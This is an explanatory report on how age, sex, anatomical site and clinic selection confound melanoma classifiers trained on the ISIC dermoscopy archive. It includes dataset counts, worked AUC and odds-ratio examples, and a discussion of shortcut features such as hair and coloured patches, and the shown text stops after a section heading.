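# Confounding by age, sex and anatomical site in dermoscopic melanoma classifiers trained on the ISIC archive

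## Dermoscopy, melanoma and the ISIC archive

A dermoscopic melanoma classifier takes a magnified photograph of a skin lesion and returns a score for how likely the lesion is to be melanoma, a serious type of skin cancer. Researchers have trained most published classifiers of this kind on the public image archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). In the archive's collections, the melanoma label correlates with the patient's age and sex and with the lesion's place on the body. A classifier can therefore gain part of its accuracy from signs of these factors in the image. Testing it on images from the same collections will not reveal this, because the same correlations hold there.

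### Melanoma and the lesions that resemble it

Melanoma is a cancer of melanocytes, the cells that make the skin's pigment. *IMA++* (Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2025) cites World Health Organization figures that attribute to melanoma about 330,000 of the 1.5 million skin cancers diagnosed in 2022, and 60,000 deaths. Simple surgery can cure melanoma at an early stage, but five-year survival is 75% once the cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes and 35% once it has reached distant ones, according to *From Principles to Practice*, a 2025 slide deck by Kurtansky, an administrator of the ISIC archive. Doctors therefore want to catch melanomas early without removing every mole.

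In dermoscopy, the doctor looks at the lesion through a lit magnifying lens, using fluid or polarised light to remove the reflection from the skin's surface, and sees structures that are invisible to the naked eye. This helps trained doctors catch a larger share of melanomas and leave a larger share of harmless lesions alone. A dermoscopic image is a photograph taken through such a lens. It usually shows the lesion near the centre with a margin of ordinary skin around it, often with hairs or gel bubbles.

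Many harmless lesions look much like melanoma under dermoscopy. Nevi, or common moles, grow from the same pigment cells as melanoma. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) write in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images* that nevi have many variants but are usually symmetric in colour and structure, while melanomas are usually, though not always, chaotic. An irregular nevus can therefore look like an early melanoma that is still fairly symmetric.

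Seborrheic keratoses are benign growths, sometimes called senile warts, that are often brown. The variant hardest to tell apart from melanoma is lichen-planus-like keratosis, a seborrheic keratosis or flat sun spot that has become inflamed and begun to regress. It can show the features of melanoma, so doctors often biopsy it. Tschandl and colleagues add that the appearance of seborrheic keratoses varies with body site and that some criteria for melanoma apply only at certain sites. Dermatologists are therefore right to consider site, and a classifier's use of it is not an error in itself.

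### The archive and its collections

ISIC is a partnership of universities, clinics and companies, founded in 2013. In July 2026, its home page listed 1,203,225 images, of which 549,571 were public and the rest under embargo. The true figures are probably a little higher, because Kurtansky's slides from 2025 have almost identical numbers and ISIC's list of collections shows later additions, including 3,008 dermoscopic images from the MEL-SELF trial of self-surveillance.

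Most public images in the ISIC archive are not dermoscopic, because nearly three quarters of them are small crops from whole-body photographs, released as a single set for a 2024 competition. Abhishek and colleagues counted more than 120,000 public dermoscopic images in late 2025, but not all of them are ready for training. *Deep Learning for Biopsy-Free Subtyping of Basal Cell Carcinoma from Dermatoscopic Images* (2026) kept the dermoscopic images with a recorded diagnosis and dropped the rarest classes, which left 53,826 images, including 32,697 nevi and 7,349 melanomas. That melanoma count is incomplete, since another research group assembled 8,530 melanoma images from the archive for a balanced dataset.

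Most researchers use named collections or the sets that ISIC released for its challenges, rather than the whole archive. In these challenges, teams train algorithms on labelled images and submit predictions for test images. According to ISIC, the leading algorithms were consistently outperforming clinicians in reader studies by 2018. The table lists the collections that matter most for melanoma classifiers.

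| Collection | Origin | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | Medical University of Vienna; a skin cancer practice in Queensland | 10,015 | Seven: melanoma, nevus, benign keratosis, basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis (with Bowen's disease), dermatofibroma, vascular lesion |
| BCN20000 | Hospital Clínic, Barcelona, 2010–2016 | 18,946 | Eight, plus "other"; squamous cell carcinoma is a class of its own |
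| MSK-1 to MSK-5 | Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, New York | 9,185 | Varies by part: nevi, melanomas, basal cell carcinomas, seborrheic keratoses and others |
| 2017 challenge | Images from the ISIC archive | 2,000 training, 150 validation, 600 test | Three: melanoma, nevus, seborrheic keratosis |
| 2019 challenge | HAM10000, BCN20000 and MSK | 25,331 training, 8,238 test | Eight, plus "unknown" in the test set only |
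| 2020 challenge | Six centres in Europe, the United States and Australia | 33,126 training, 10,982 test | Two: melanoma and benign |
| 2024 challenge | Crops of single lesions from 3D total-body photographs; not dermoscopy | 401,059 training, test size undisclosed | Two: malignant and benign |

Reported dataset sizes differ slightly between sources. In *BCN20000*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2019) described 19,424 images of 5,583 lesions, about 500 more images than the archive now lists. They chose the Barcelona material to be difficult, including lesions that were on nails or mucosa, too large for the lens, or lightly pigmented. HAM10000 excludes nail, mucosal and wholly unpigmented lesions. Each clinic also selected patients differently, which is one source of the correlations with age and site.

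The collections overlap. HAM10000 is the training set of the 2018 diagnosis challenge, and ISIC's download page also lists it as part of the 2019 set. A paper that reports results on "ISIC 2019 and HAM10000" has therefore not tested its classifier on two independent datasets. Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, removed 14,310 duplicates from the training images of the 2016 to 2020 challenges, and found some images in both training and test sets. Such images inflate the test result because the classifier has already been trained on them. Only five of the 35 prominent papers they surveyed mentioned removing duplicates.

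*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) found no image identifier from the 2018 set in the 2020 set, but the Medical University of Vienna and the University of Queensland contributed images to both.

### What a metadata record contains

Each image comes with metadata about the patient and the lesion. One ISIC dermoscopic record describes an invasive melanoma 0.30 mm deep and 1.5 mm across. Its `age_approx` field is 45, `sex` is "female", and `anatom_site_general` is "lower extremity". The diagnosis is based on histopathology, a pathologist's examination of the tissue under a microscope.

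ISIC groups ages into five-year intervals to prevent patients from being identified, and records every age above 85 as 85 (ISIC data dictionary, 2024). The woman in the record may therefore not have been exactly 45. ISIC also publishes a total-body-photograph record of a man listed as 85 with a lesion on the head or neck, who could have been 97.

Sex is recorded as male or female. The general site has eight possible values, including the front, side and back of the torso; merging those three leaves six regions (head/neck, torso, upper extremity, lower extremity, palms/soles and oral/genital). ISIC does not require contributors to supply any of these fields, so some records lack them. In April 2026 it announced a new, hierarchical field for body site, and studies from before that date use the older codes.

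Two other fields matter when testing a classifier. The patient identifier links images of the same person, but only within one upload, so a patient who appears in two uploads can have two identifiers. The diagnosis method field indicates how reliable the label is. In HAM10000, pathology confirmed the diagnosis for 53% of the images. The other labels rest on follow-up that showed no change, expert agreement, or microscopy of living skin. Tschandl and colleagues used those methods only for benign lesions, so every melanoma in the collection was confirmed by pathology, but many nevi were diagnosed without it.

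### How researchers train and score a classifier

In the simplest setup, the classifier receives only the image. *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) is a typical case. Its researchers labelled each of the 25,331 training images from the 2019 challenge as melanoma or non-melanoma and set aside a random quarter (6,332 images) to check the result. Melanomas were the smaller class, so they repeated melanoma images in the remaining 18,999 until the two classes were equal.

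Training then runs in a loop:

1. A neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, turns the pixels of an image into a score *p* between 0 and 1.
2. The training program compares the score with the label. A common penalty is −log(*p*) for a melanoma and −log(1 − *p*) for anything else. A melanoma with a score of 0.9 costs 0.11, and one with a score of 0.1 costs 2.30.
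3. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and moves on to further images.

A classifier can learn any image pattern that lowers its training loss, whether the pattern is a sign of cancer or of old age. Splitting the data randomly by image also has a weakness, because BCN20000 averages more than three images per lesion and two photographs of the same lesion can end up on opposite sides of the split.

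The usual measures of a classifier are sensitivity, the share of melanomas it flags, and specificity, the share of benign lesions it does not flag. Suppose a classifier gives two melanomas scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign lesions scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the doctor acts on every score above 0.5, the classifier flags one of the two melanomas, for a sensitivity of 50%, and leaves two of the three benign lesions unflagged, for a specificity of 67%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the second melanoma and raises sensitivity to 100%. Specificity stays at 67% in this example, but lowering the threshold usually reduces it.

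The AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion. The five lesions form six melanoma–benign pairs, and the melanoma scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier when melanomas are rare. The 2020 training set has 584 melanomas among 33,126 images (1.8%), so a program that called every lesion benign would be right 98.2% of the time and miss every melanoma. Even a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag about 3,250 benign lesions along with about 526 melanomas.

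### Confounders and shortcuts

A confounder is a variable related to both the diagnosis and other features of the image, so that those features predict the diagnosis without being signs of the disease. Age is an example, because older skin tends to have more sun damage. Tschandl and colleagues describe marks of this damage, sun spots and widened blood vessels, in the skin around their Australian patients' lesions, and they deliberately left them in the images. Suppose a clinic contributes 100 melanomas and 100 nevi, and 80 of the melanoma patients but only 30 of the nevus patients are over 60. Sun-damaged skin around a lesion would then predict melanoma even if the lesion itself were covered up.

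A shortcut is a feature that a classifier relies on because it predicts the label in the training data, even though it may not do so elsewhere. Suppose everyone over 60 in the example has visible sun damage and nobody younger does. A classifier that flagged sun damage and ignored the lesion would have a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 70% and an AUC of 0.75, counting ties as half. At a second clinic, where 80 of every 100 nevus patients are also over 60, the same classifier would have a specificity of only 20% and an AUC of 0.5.

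### Melanoma against the rest, or malignant against benign

Studies that seem to report the same kind of result often set the classifier different tasks. In some, the classifier separates melanoma from everything else. *A Comparative Evaluation of Pre-trained Convolutional Neural Networks for Melanoma Detection* (2026) did this on the 2018 set, so basal cell carcinoma, a cancer, was in the same class as harmless moles. In other studies, the classifier separates malignant lesions from benign ones. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis* (2026) grouped basal cell carcinoma with melanoma as "cancer present". Older studies often compared melanomas only with nevi.

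If only melanoma counts as positive, HAM10000 has 1,113 positive images, or 11% of the dataset. Adding the 514 images of basal cell carcinoma and the 327 of actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease raises the total to 1,954, or 20%. Including the last group is open to dispute, since some specialists regard these lesions as precursors of cancer rather than cancers.

Some of the archive's own labels are ambiguous too. One ISIC record, of an atypical growth of pigment cells on the back of a woman of about 45, is labelled "benign" in the older two-category field and "indeterminate" in the newer three-category one. A researcher who switched fields would have to decide again how to handle the record.

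The task also affects whether a confounder raises or lowers a classifier's score. Actinic keratoses are more common on the face than elsewhere, so a classifier can learn to score facial skin lower if they are labelled "not melanoma" and higher if they are labelled malignant. Findings about body site from one kind of study therefore do not apply directly to the other.

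## Why age, sex and body site go with the melanoma label

Age, sex and body site correlate with the melanoma label in the ISIC collections for two reasons. First, melanoma is more common in some people, and on some parts of the body, than in others. Second, clinics select whom to photograph, which lesions to remove and which images to share. This selection can strengthen, weaken or reverse a correlation, and the training images contain only the combined result of biology and selection.

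### What biology contributes

Melanoma becomes more common with age. Lanna, Tartaglia and colleagues (2020) note in *Melanocytic lesion in children and adolescents* that it is rare in children. *Little Patients, Big Issues*, a report on fast-growing moles in childhood, cites an estimate that children and adolescents account for 1% to 4% of all melanomas.

The age difference is large even among lesions that doctors suspect of being melanoma. *Using Multiple Dermoscopic Photographs of One Lesion Improves Melanoma Classification* (2023) gives the ages for 656 such lesions, from 617 patients aged 18 to 95.

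| Age | Melanomas | Nevi | Melanoma share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 7 | 82 | 8% |
| 35–54 | 47 | 124 | 27% |
| 55–74 | 124 | 105 | 54% |
| Over 74 | 115 | 52 | 69% |

A score based only on these four age brackets would have an AUC of 0.73. The rates describe lesions that doctors had already picked out as suspicious, not the general population. But every lesion met the same entry condition, so the age gap cannot come from combining, for example, melanomas from a cancer clinic with healthy children from a school.

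HAM10000 has the same tendency. In *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) plotted age by diagnosis and found significant differences between the seven classes, with melanoma mostly in older patients.

Site and sex are linked to each other as well as to melanoma. Melanomas are more common on the trunk in men and on the legs in women, so the link between a site and melanoma depends on the patient's sex. Abbasi-Sureshjani, Raumanns and colleagues (2020) point out in *Risk of Training Diagnostic Algorithms on Data with Demographic Bias* that some melanoma subtypes are more common in one sex than in the other, and that this can matter for the diagnosis.

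Among the 656 suspicious lesions, 65 of the 87 on the face, scalp or neck were melanomas (75%), compared with 109 of the 306 on the back, chest or abdomen (36%), an odds ratio of 5.3. Age may explain part of this difference, since older people have had more years of sun on the face.

### The counts in the 2020 challenge set

*A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 ISIC training set and gives the counts needed to measure these associations. The shares and odds ratios in the table are calculated from those counts.

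| Site | Melanomas | Benign lesions | Melanoma share | Odds ratio against torso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head/neck | 74 | 1,781 | 4.0% | 2.7 |
| Oral/genital | 4 | 120 | 3.2% | 2.2 |
| Upper extremity | 111 | 4,872 | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| Unknown | 9 | 518 | 1.7% | 1.1 |
| Torso | 257 | 16,588 | 1.5% | 1 |
| Lower extremity | 124 | 8,293 | 1.5% | 0.97 |
| Palms/soles | 5 | 370 | 1.3% | 0.87 |

The odds of melanoma are 74/1,781 (0.0416) for the head and neck and 257/16,588 (0.0155) for the torso, an odds ratio of 2.7. The figures for palms/soles and oral/genital lesions are based on five and four melanomas, so a few cases more or less would change them a lot.

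The same table gives the AUC of a score based only on site. Each lesion's score is the melanoma share of its site, and each of the 584 melanomas is compared with each of the 32,542 benign lesions, about 19.0 million pairs in all. A melanoma on the head or neck scores higher than the 30,761 benign lesions elsewhere and ties with the 1,781 on the head or neck. With each tie counted as half, this adds 31,651.5 to the total for each such melanoma, or 2.34 million for all 74. The total over all sites is 10.74 million, which divided by the number of pairs gives an AUC of 0.57.

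This is only slightly better than chance. Three quarters of the images show the torso or a leg, where the melanoma shares are almost equal, and only 6% show the head or neck.

Site alone therefore cannot explain the results of a good classifier. Suppose a score based on the lesion has an AUC of 0.90, and that it and the site score are independent and follow bell curves of equal width within each class. Adding site would raise the AUC to 0.902, a gain that most test sets are too small to detect. Age could matter more, because under the same assumptions, adding a score as informative as the age brackets of the 656 suspicious lesions would raise the AUC to 0.92.

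A small change in AUC can accompany a large effect on a few patients. If a classifier had learned the odds ratio of 2.7, it would estimate the odds of melanoma as 2.7 times as high for a lesion on the face as for an equally suspicious one on the back. At a fixed threshold, it would flag more harmless lesions on the face and miss more melanomas on the back, with little change in the overall AUC.

Rotemberg and colleagues counted sex by patient instead of by image. Of the 1,077 men, 260 (24%) had at least one melanoma in the set, compared with 168 of the 977 women (17%), an odds ratio of 1.5. A score based only on sex would separate patients with a melanoma from those without one with an AUC of 0.55.

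Patients with a melanoma were also older, with an average age of 57.7 against 49.6 for patients without one. The age gap between melanoma images and benign images is probably smaller, because 6,343 of the benign images come from patients who also had a melanoma. For the same reason, the sex difference is probably smaller between images than between patients.

### How clinics choose patients and lesions

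None of these figures describes the general population. Rotemberg and colleagues report how each of the contributing clinics found its patients, and the rules differ:

- **New York.** Memorial Sloan Kettering runs a high-risk clinic. Its staff searched for patients with several imaged lesions and a biopsy-confirmed melanoma.
- **Barcelona.** The Hospital Clínic, a referral centre for melanoma, supplied removed lesions and benign lesions with more than a year and a half of follow-up.
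- **Vienna.** The Medical University supplied patients with at least three dermoscopic images from its follow-up programme. Most had fair skin, many nevi and a personal or family history of melanoma. It left out lesions that do not arise from pigment cells.
- **Sydney.** Two high-risk clinics photographed lesions that worried the doctor or the patient, and every lesion before surgery.
- **Brisbane.** The University of Queensland drew on three studies. One recruited from the electoral roll, and the others followed people at high risk, including patients under treatment for advanced melanoma.

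Only the electoral-roll study resembles a sample of the general population. The New York rule also links the clinic to the diagnosis, because patients there, unlike those in Vienna, had to have had a melanoma to be included.

Doctors never biopsied 31,118 of the 33,126 lesions (94%). The benign label of these lesions is based on expert agreement or on at least six months without suspicious change. The 2,008 biopsied lesions include 584 melanomas and 1,424 benign lesions, so melanomas make up 29% of the biopsied lesions but only 1.8% of all lesions.

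Rotemberg and colleagues tried to make patients with and without a melanoma comparable by matching them on the number of images. This removed 4.1% of the images and left both groups with an average of 16 lesions per patient. They also chose among repeat photographs so that the dates would be similar, to limit differences in lighting and cameras. They do not describe matching on age or sex.

Many other collections in the archive contain only or mostly lesions that doctors thought worth removing. Most lesions in BCN20000 had to be cut out, according to Combalia and colleagues. Among the New York sets, ISIC lists all lesions in MSK-2, MSK-3 and MSK-4 as biopsy-confirmed. The images in MSK-4 came from a search for patients with a history or suspicion of melanoma. MSK-5, by contrast, consists of 111 seborrheic keratoses, growths typical of older skin, which three experts judged benign without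 a biopsy.

Other sets consist of lesions that doctors chose to monitor instead of biopsying or diagnosing at once. In November 2026, ISIC added one such set, with 39,171 images of lesions that doctors had photographed at least twice, about 3 to 36 months apart. ISIC notes that the reasons for photographing each lesion are not available.

A hypothetical town shows how much such rules can matter. Its residents under 60 have 1,000 nevi and 2 melanomas, and those over 60 have 1,000 nevi and 10 melanomas, so the odds ratio for melanoma in the older group is 5. In each age group, 100 of the nevi look irregular. Doctors remove every melanoma and every irregular nevus, and in older patients they also remove 90 ordinary-looking nevi as a precaution.

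A collection of the removed lesions has 2 melanomas and 100 nevi from younger patients, and 10 melanomas and 190 nevi from older ones. The odds ratio for melanoma in older versus younger patients falls to 2.6. If a follow-up programme then adds photographs of the 900 nevi that younger patients did not have removed, the odds ratio rises to 26, although nobody's risk of melanoma has changed.

Among the removed nevi, irregularity is also correlated with age, although the two are unrelated in the town. Every removed nevus from a younger patient is irregular, while nearly half of those from older patients look ordinary. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls this collider bias: two unrelated things become correlated among the cases a researcher keeps because both affect which cases are kept. Here, irregularity and age both affect whether a doctor removes a nevus.

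### One dataset, four sources

HAM10000 is a real example of such a mixture. Tschandl and colleagues built it from four sets of images, in which the share of melanomas ranges from under 1% to 20%.

| Source | Main equipment | Images | Melanomas | Melanoma share | Confirmed by pathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, current database | DermLite FOTO | 3,363 | 680 | 20% | 77% |
| Vienna, old slides | Heine Dermaphot, on film | 439 | 67 | 15% | 100% |
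| Queensland practice | DermLite Fluid or DL3 | 2,259 | 342 | 15% | 100% |
| Vienna, follow-up programme | MoleMax HD | 3,954 | 24 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The odds of melanoma are 29 times higher in the Queensland images than in those from the Vienna follow-up programme. The Queensland images come from a primary-care practice in an area where skin cancer is common, and its patients typically have severe sun damage. The Vienna programme examines high-risk patients, most of whom have many nevi, every 6 to 12 months, and its doctors mainly monitor nevi that look atypical. People who enter such a programme because they have many nevi are often fairly young.

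A score based only on which of the four sources an image came from would separate melanoma from everything else with an AUC of 0.73. That is well above the 0.57 for body site in the 2020 set, although the two datasets differ in other ways. A classifier isn't given the source's name, but it could infer the source from differences in the cameras and the skin around the lesion.

Tschandl and colleagues report that doctors photographed some of the melanomas from the follow-up programme a second time with the DermLite camera, and that these extra images went into the other Vienna series. This ties the camera even more closely to the label. The researchers cropped all the MoleMax images to a common size and corrected unusual colours by hand, which should remove some signs of the source but probably not all.

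Repeated photographs of the same patient also distort the balance. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) took the archive's dermoscopic images labelled benign or malignant and removed exact duplicates and images without an age, which left 69,982. They then removed multiple images of the same patient. This cut the benign images by 53% but the malignant ones by only 17%, raising the malignant share from 12% to 20%. A few patients with many photographed moles had supplied much of the benign class, so their ages, sexes and skin types were overrepresented in it.

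### Children's moles and coloured patches

The Study of Nevi in Children (SONIC) is an extreme case of selection. Its 9,251 images in the archive are all of benign moles in children. ISIC states that the benign labels are based on clinical assessment, a lack of change over time, or both.

SONIC was designed to study how moles develop, not to represent patients with suspected cancer. Moles often appear in the first two decades of life. The researchers recruited children aged 11 to 14 from all the schools in the Framingham, Massachusetts, district and followed some of their moles until the children were 17, according to the Skin Cancer Foundation's *Principles for Melanoma Diagnosis Learned From the Study of Nevi in Children*.

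The study also covered only one body site. In *Clinical and dermoscopic stability and volatility of melanocytic nevi*, Scope, Dusza and colleagues describe photographing each child's back and taking dermoscopic images of up to four moles on it. Adding SONIC to a training set therefore adds thousands of benign torso lesions from young patients, which lowers the share of melanomas both among torso lesions and among young patients' lesions.

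Many SONIC images also show a brightly coloured patch beside the mole. For *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (2021), Nauta, Walsh and colleagues downloaded 21,804 images from the archive. They found coloured patches in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. The number of images with patches is close to the size of the SONIC collection.

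In that download, a score based only on whether a patch is absent would have an AUC of 0.73. The patches have no medical meaning, but in these images they are correlated with youth, the back and a benign label. A researcher who finds that a classifier responds to "young skin" would therefore have to check that it is not responding to the patches. Removing the patches would still leave age correlated with the label, because the patients would still be children without melanoma.

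### Sex points in different directions

The association between sex and melanoma changes direction between sources in the ISIC archive. The odds ratio for melanoma in images from women compared with images from men ranges from 0.475 (less than half the odds) to 1.185 (19% higher odds). Chance may account for part of this spread, especially in small sources.

Counted by patient, the 2020 set has an odds ratio of 1.5 for men, equivalent to 0.65 for women, which is within the range. In the archive images that Raumanns and colleagues kept, women had 3,012 malignant and 13,207 benign lesions, and men had 4,062 malignant and 15,603 benign. The odds ratio for women is therefore 0.88, but this covers all skin cancers, not just melanoma.

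Raumanns and colleagues also list the counts for two collections they kept for testing. In a Brazilian set of smartphone photographs, the odds ratio of malignancy for women compared with men was 0.69 after they excluded lesions without a biopsy. In an Italian dermoscopic set it was 1.17, but with 294 malignant lesions this is compatible with no association.

Men and women differ in where their melanomas grow and in which subtypes they get, so sex can help a doctor interpret a lesion even in a sample where melanoma makes up the same share of lesions in both sexes. A correlation between sex and diagnosis in the data is therefore not necessarily an error to remove.

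It is also unsafe to assume that the archive's correlation between sex and melanoma reflects a biological difference in risk, because a fixed difference would not by itself produce odds ratios on both sides of 1. Patient selection or age could produce them. Men are over-represented among the archive's patients older than about 65, so part of any excess of melanoma in men may come from their age.

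### The causal paths

Causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another, help to keep these explanations apart. Four paths connect age and the clinic to the image and its label:

1. **Age → melanoma → lesion.** Older patients have melanoma more often, and melanoma changes how the lesion looks. A classifier should use the second arrow.
2. **Age → skin and nevi.** Age changes the image without any cancer, through sun damage and changes in the moles themselves. Lanna and colleagues note that the most common dermoscopic patterns of nevi vary with a person's age.
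3. **Clinic → patients.** A clinic's specialty and entry rules determine how old its patients are, how much sun damage they have and how many of their lesions are melanomas.
4. **Clinic → equipment.** The clinic also determines the camera, the lighting, the fluid under the lens and any patch or ruler beside the lesion.

Age is a confounder because the first two paths start from it, and it would remain one even in a perfect random sample of the population. The clinic is also a confounder because it affects both the share of melanomas and the look of the photograph, but a better sampling plan could remove its influence on the label.

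The two confounders are also linked, because the clinic affects the patients' ages. *Causality matters in medical imaging* discusses a study in which patients' ages differ between clinics, and recommends giving the model the age along with the image to block the path from clinic through age to image. Blocking the remaining path, through the equipment, would require knowing the camera, and Rotemberg and colleagues state that nobody recorded the devices for the 2020 set.

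### When a correlation is medical knowledge

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning via Conditional Prevalence Adjustment*, offer a way to separate what should carry over to a new clinic from what should not. They assume that a given disease in a given kind of patient produces the same kinds of image everywhere. Clinics may differ in how common the disease is in each group of patients. Under this assumption, Bayes' rule splits the odds of melanoma into two factors:

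odds of melanoma, given the image, patient and clinic = odds of melanoma for such patients at that clinic × strength of the evidence in the image

The second factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the image is if the lesion is a melanoma than if it is benign, for a patient of that kind. This ratio stays the same across clinics, but the first factor changes. A new clinic can estimate the first factor from records of age, sex, site and diagnosis, without any images.

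If an image has a likelihood ratio of 10 for melanoma, the probability of melanoma at the rates in the 2020 set would be 29% for a lesion on the head or neck and 13% for one on the torso. Melanoma was much more common among the 656 suspicious lesions, so the same likelihood ratio would give 97% on the face, scalp or neck and 85% on the back, chest or abdomen, assuming the benign lesions in the two sets are alike. Site helps in both settings, but a classifier that learned how common melanoma is at each site in one setting would give badly wrong probabilities in the other.

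The assumption is weakest for equipment. If two clinics use different cameras, the same disease in the same kind of patient produces different images, so the likelihood ratio from one clinic does not apply at the other unless the camera is one of the recorded variables.

A correlation is useful medical knowledge if it also holds among the patients on whom doctors will use the classifier. The correlation with age mostly does, because the risk of melanoma rises with age in any ordinary population. Age can also help doctors diagnose particular lesions. *Little Patients, Big Issues* describes Spitz nevi, benign moles that grow quickly and can look like melanoma. They occur mostly in children and young women, so the patient's age helps a doctor tell them from melanoma.

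But the size of the age effect in a training set depends partly on how the images were collected, as the invented town illustrates. The same is true of the odds ratio of 2.7 for the head and neck. Follow-up programmes photograph thousands of moles, many of them on the trunk, and few clinics photograph harmless spots on the face in such numbers. This probably explains some of the difference in melanoma share.

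Nguyen and colleagues argue against discarding every unstable correlation. If the link between a confounder and the disease is weaker at a new clinic but still present, using it can still improve predictions. Their argument does not apply when the link reverses, as it can for sex, or vanishes, as it does for coloured patches in a clinic that does not use them.

Even a correlation in the right direction can do harm if the training data exaggerate it. The 656 suspicious lesions included seven melanomas in patients under 35. A classifier trained on thousands of images of children's moles, none of them melanomas, could learn to treat lesions on young skin as almost certainly benign. It would then be most likely to miss melanomas in patients like those seven.

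## Whether classifiers read these variables from the image and use them

A melanoma classifier can use a patient's age, sex or body site only if the image contains signs of it. But a sign can be present in the image, and even inside the network, without affecting the melanoma score. Researchers can train a network to predict sex from an image to find out whether it is visible there, but they have to study the melanoma classifier's own scores to find out whether that classifier uses it.

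There is fairly strong evidence that networks can detect age, sex and body site in dermoscopic images. They can predict sex and, roughly, body site, and classifiers trained only to recognise disease contain information about age and sex. There is less evidence on whether classifiers use this information. In the main test so far, most classifiers' outputs varied with age even among lesions with the same diagnosis, but few varied with sex. The test did not include body site.

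### Predicting sex from a dermoscopic image

Dermoscopic images rarely show anything a person would use to tell a man from a woman. To see whether a neural network could do so, researchers trained one on 45,924 dermoscopic images from the ISIC archive with a recorded sex and tested it on 23,461 such images from other clinics. They trained the same network five times from different random starting points, and the average AUC on the test images was 0.78.

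Because no clinic supplied both sets, the network could gain little from recognising a clinic's camera. Most of its success probably comes from signs that appear in images from many clinics.

The researchers first looked for these signs by sorting images into 20 groups of similar appearance. They compared the group that the network most often classed as male with the one it most often classed as female, and found far more hair in the male group. They then trained a hair detector on 1,000 images they had labelled by hand, and used it to select a new training set in which hair was equally common in both sexes. After they retrained the network on this set, the group it most often classed as male stood out for its stickers, small markers that doctors place beside a lesion.

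They also generated pairs of artificial images. A program changed a random artificial lesion until the network gave a probability above 95% that it came from a woman, then changed the same starting image until the probability that it came from a man was above 95%. The researchers discarded about 60% of the starting images because they failed to reach one of these targets within ten steps. In 1,000 successful pairs, they noted the features that repeatedly differed in the same direction. Their final list from all these methods was age, hair, stickers, redness, rulers, pigmentation and gel.

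### How much of the performance hair explains

To measure the contribution of each feature, the researchers reweighted the test images so that the feature no longer predicted sex, and then recalculated the AUC. Each image received this weight:

weight = 1 / (probability of the patient's actual sex, given the feature)

Suppose a test set has 100 images from men, 60 with visible hair, and 100 from women, 20 with visible hair.

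| Group | Images | Probability of this sex, given hair or no hair | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hair | 60 | 60/80 = 0.75 | 1.33 | 80 |
| Women, hair | 20 | 20/80 = 0.25 | 4 | 80 |
| Men, no hair | 40 | 40/120 = 0.33 | 3 | 120 |
| Women, no hair | 80 | 80/120 = 0.67 | 1.5 | 120 |

After weighting, hairy images come equally from men and women, and so do hairless ones. A network that looked only at hair would have an AUC of 0.70 before the weighting and 0.50 after it. The researchers express the loss as a share of the largest possible loss:

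share explained = (AUC before − AUC after) / (AUC before − 0.5)

For the hair-only network in the example, the share is 100%. For the real network, the seven features together explained about 44% of the performance, and hair alone about 37%. Balancing hair would therefore lower the AUC from 0.78 to about 0.68, and balancing all seven features would lower it to about 0.66.

Hair is a plausible sign of sex, since men usually have more body hair, but the method cannot separate the effect of hair from the effects of features that occur with it. If hairy images more often show the chest, for example, balancing hair also partly balances body site. The small contribution of some other features is also hard to interpret. Only two test images had stickers, so the test could hardly have detected a network's reliance on them.

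More than half of the performance remains unexplained. Body site was not among the seven features, but it could well explain some of the rest, because men and women have lesions photographed on different parts of the body. The researchers did check diagnoses and found that some were associated with sex, but most of these associations were weak, and some reversed between the training and test clinics.

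### Predicting body site

Jaworek-Korjakowska, Brodzicki and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Based Approach*, trained networks to sort HAM10000 images into three groups: face and head, trunk and extremities, and palms and soles. Their best network classified 91.45% of the test images correctly, and four others scored between 87% and 90%.

Whether 91% accuracy is a strong result depends on the make-up of the test set. Of the 7,222 original images, 6,225 show the trunk or extremities, so a classifier that always gave that answer would be right 86% of the time. But the researchers made rotated, sheared and zoomed copies of the face images and the palm and sole images to bring all three groups to a similar size. They report 21 copies of each of the 295 palm and sole images, 6,195 in all. Those 295 are all the palm and sole images in the collection, including those set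 aside for testing, which suggests that the researchers balanced the test set too. If so, always giving the same answer would be right only about a third of the time, and 91% is a strong result.

The result still comes from a single collection. The test set was a fifth of the data, so it contained only about 59 original images of palms and soles. The three groups are also coarse. Most images in the archive show the torso, arms or legs, and the networks did not have to distinguish between these sites.

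Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to the output, suggest that the best network identified palms and soles mostly from the surrounding skin, which has a distinctive pattern of ridges. It appeared to identify the face and trunk mostly from the lesion itself, so cropping out the surrounding skin would not necessarily hide the body site.

A melanoma classifier trained on these images could benefit from recognising the anatomical site. According to counts from Jaworek-Korjakowska and colleagues, melanomas make up 14.5% of the face and head images, 7.9% of the trunk and extremity images, and 5.4% of the palm and sole images.

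### Information inside a disease classifier

Researchers trained the networks described so far to predict sex or site. A disease classifier may learn the same information without being trained to predict it.

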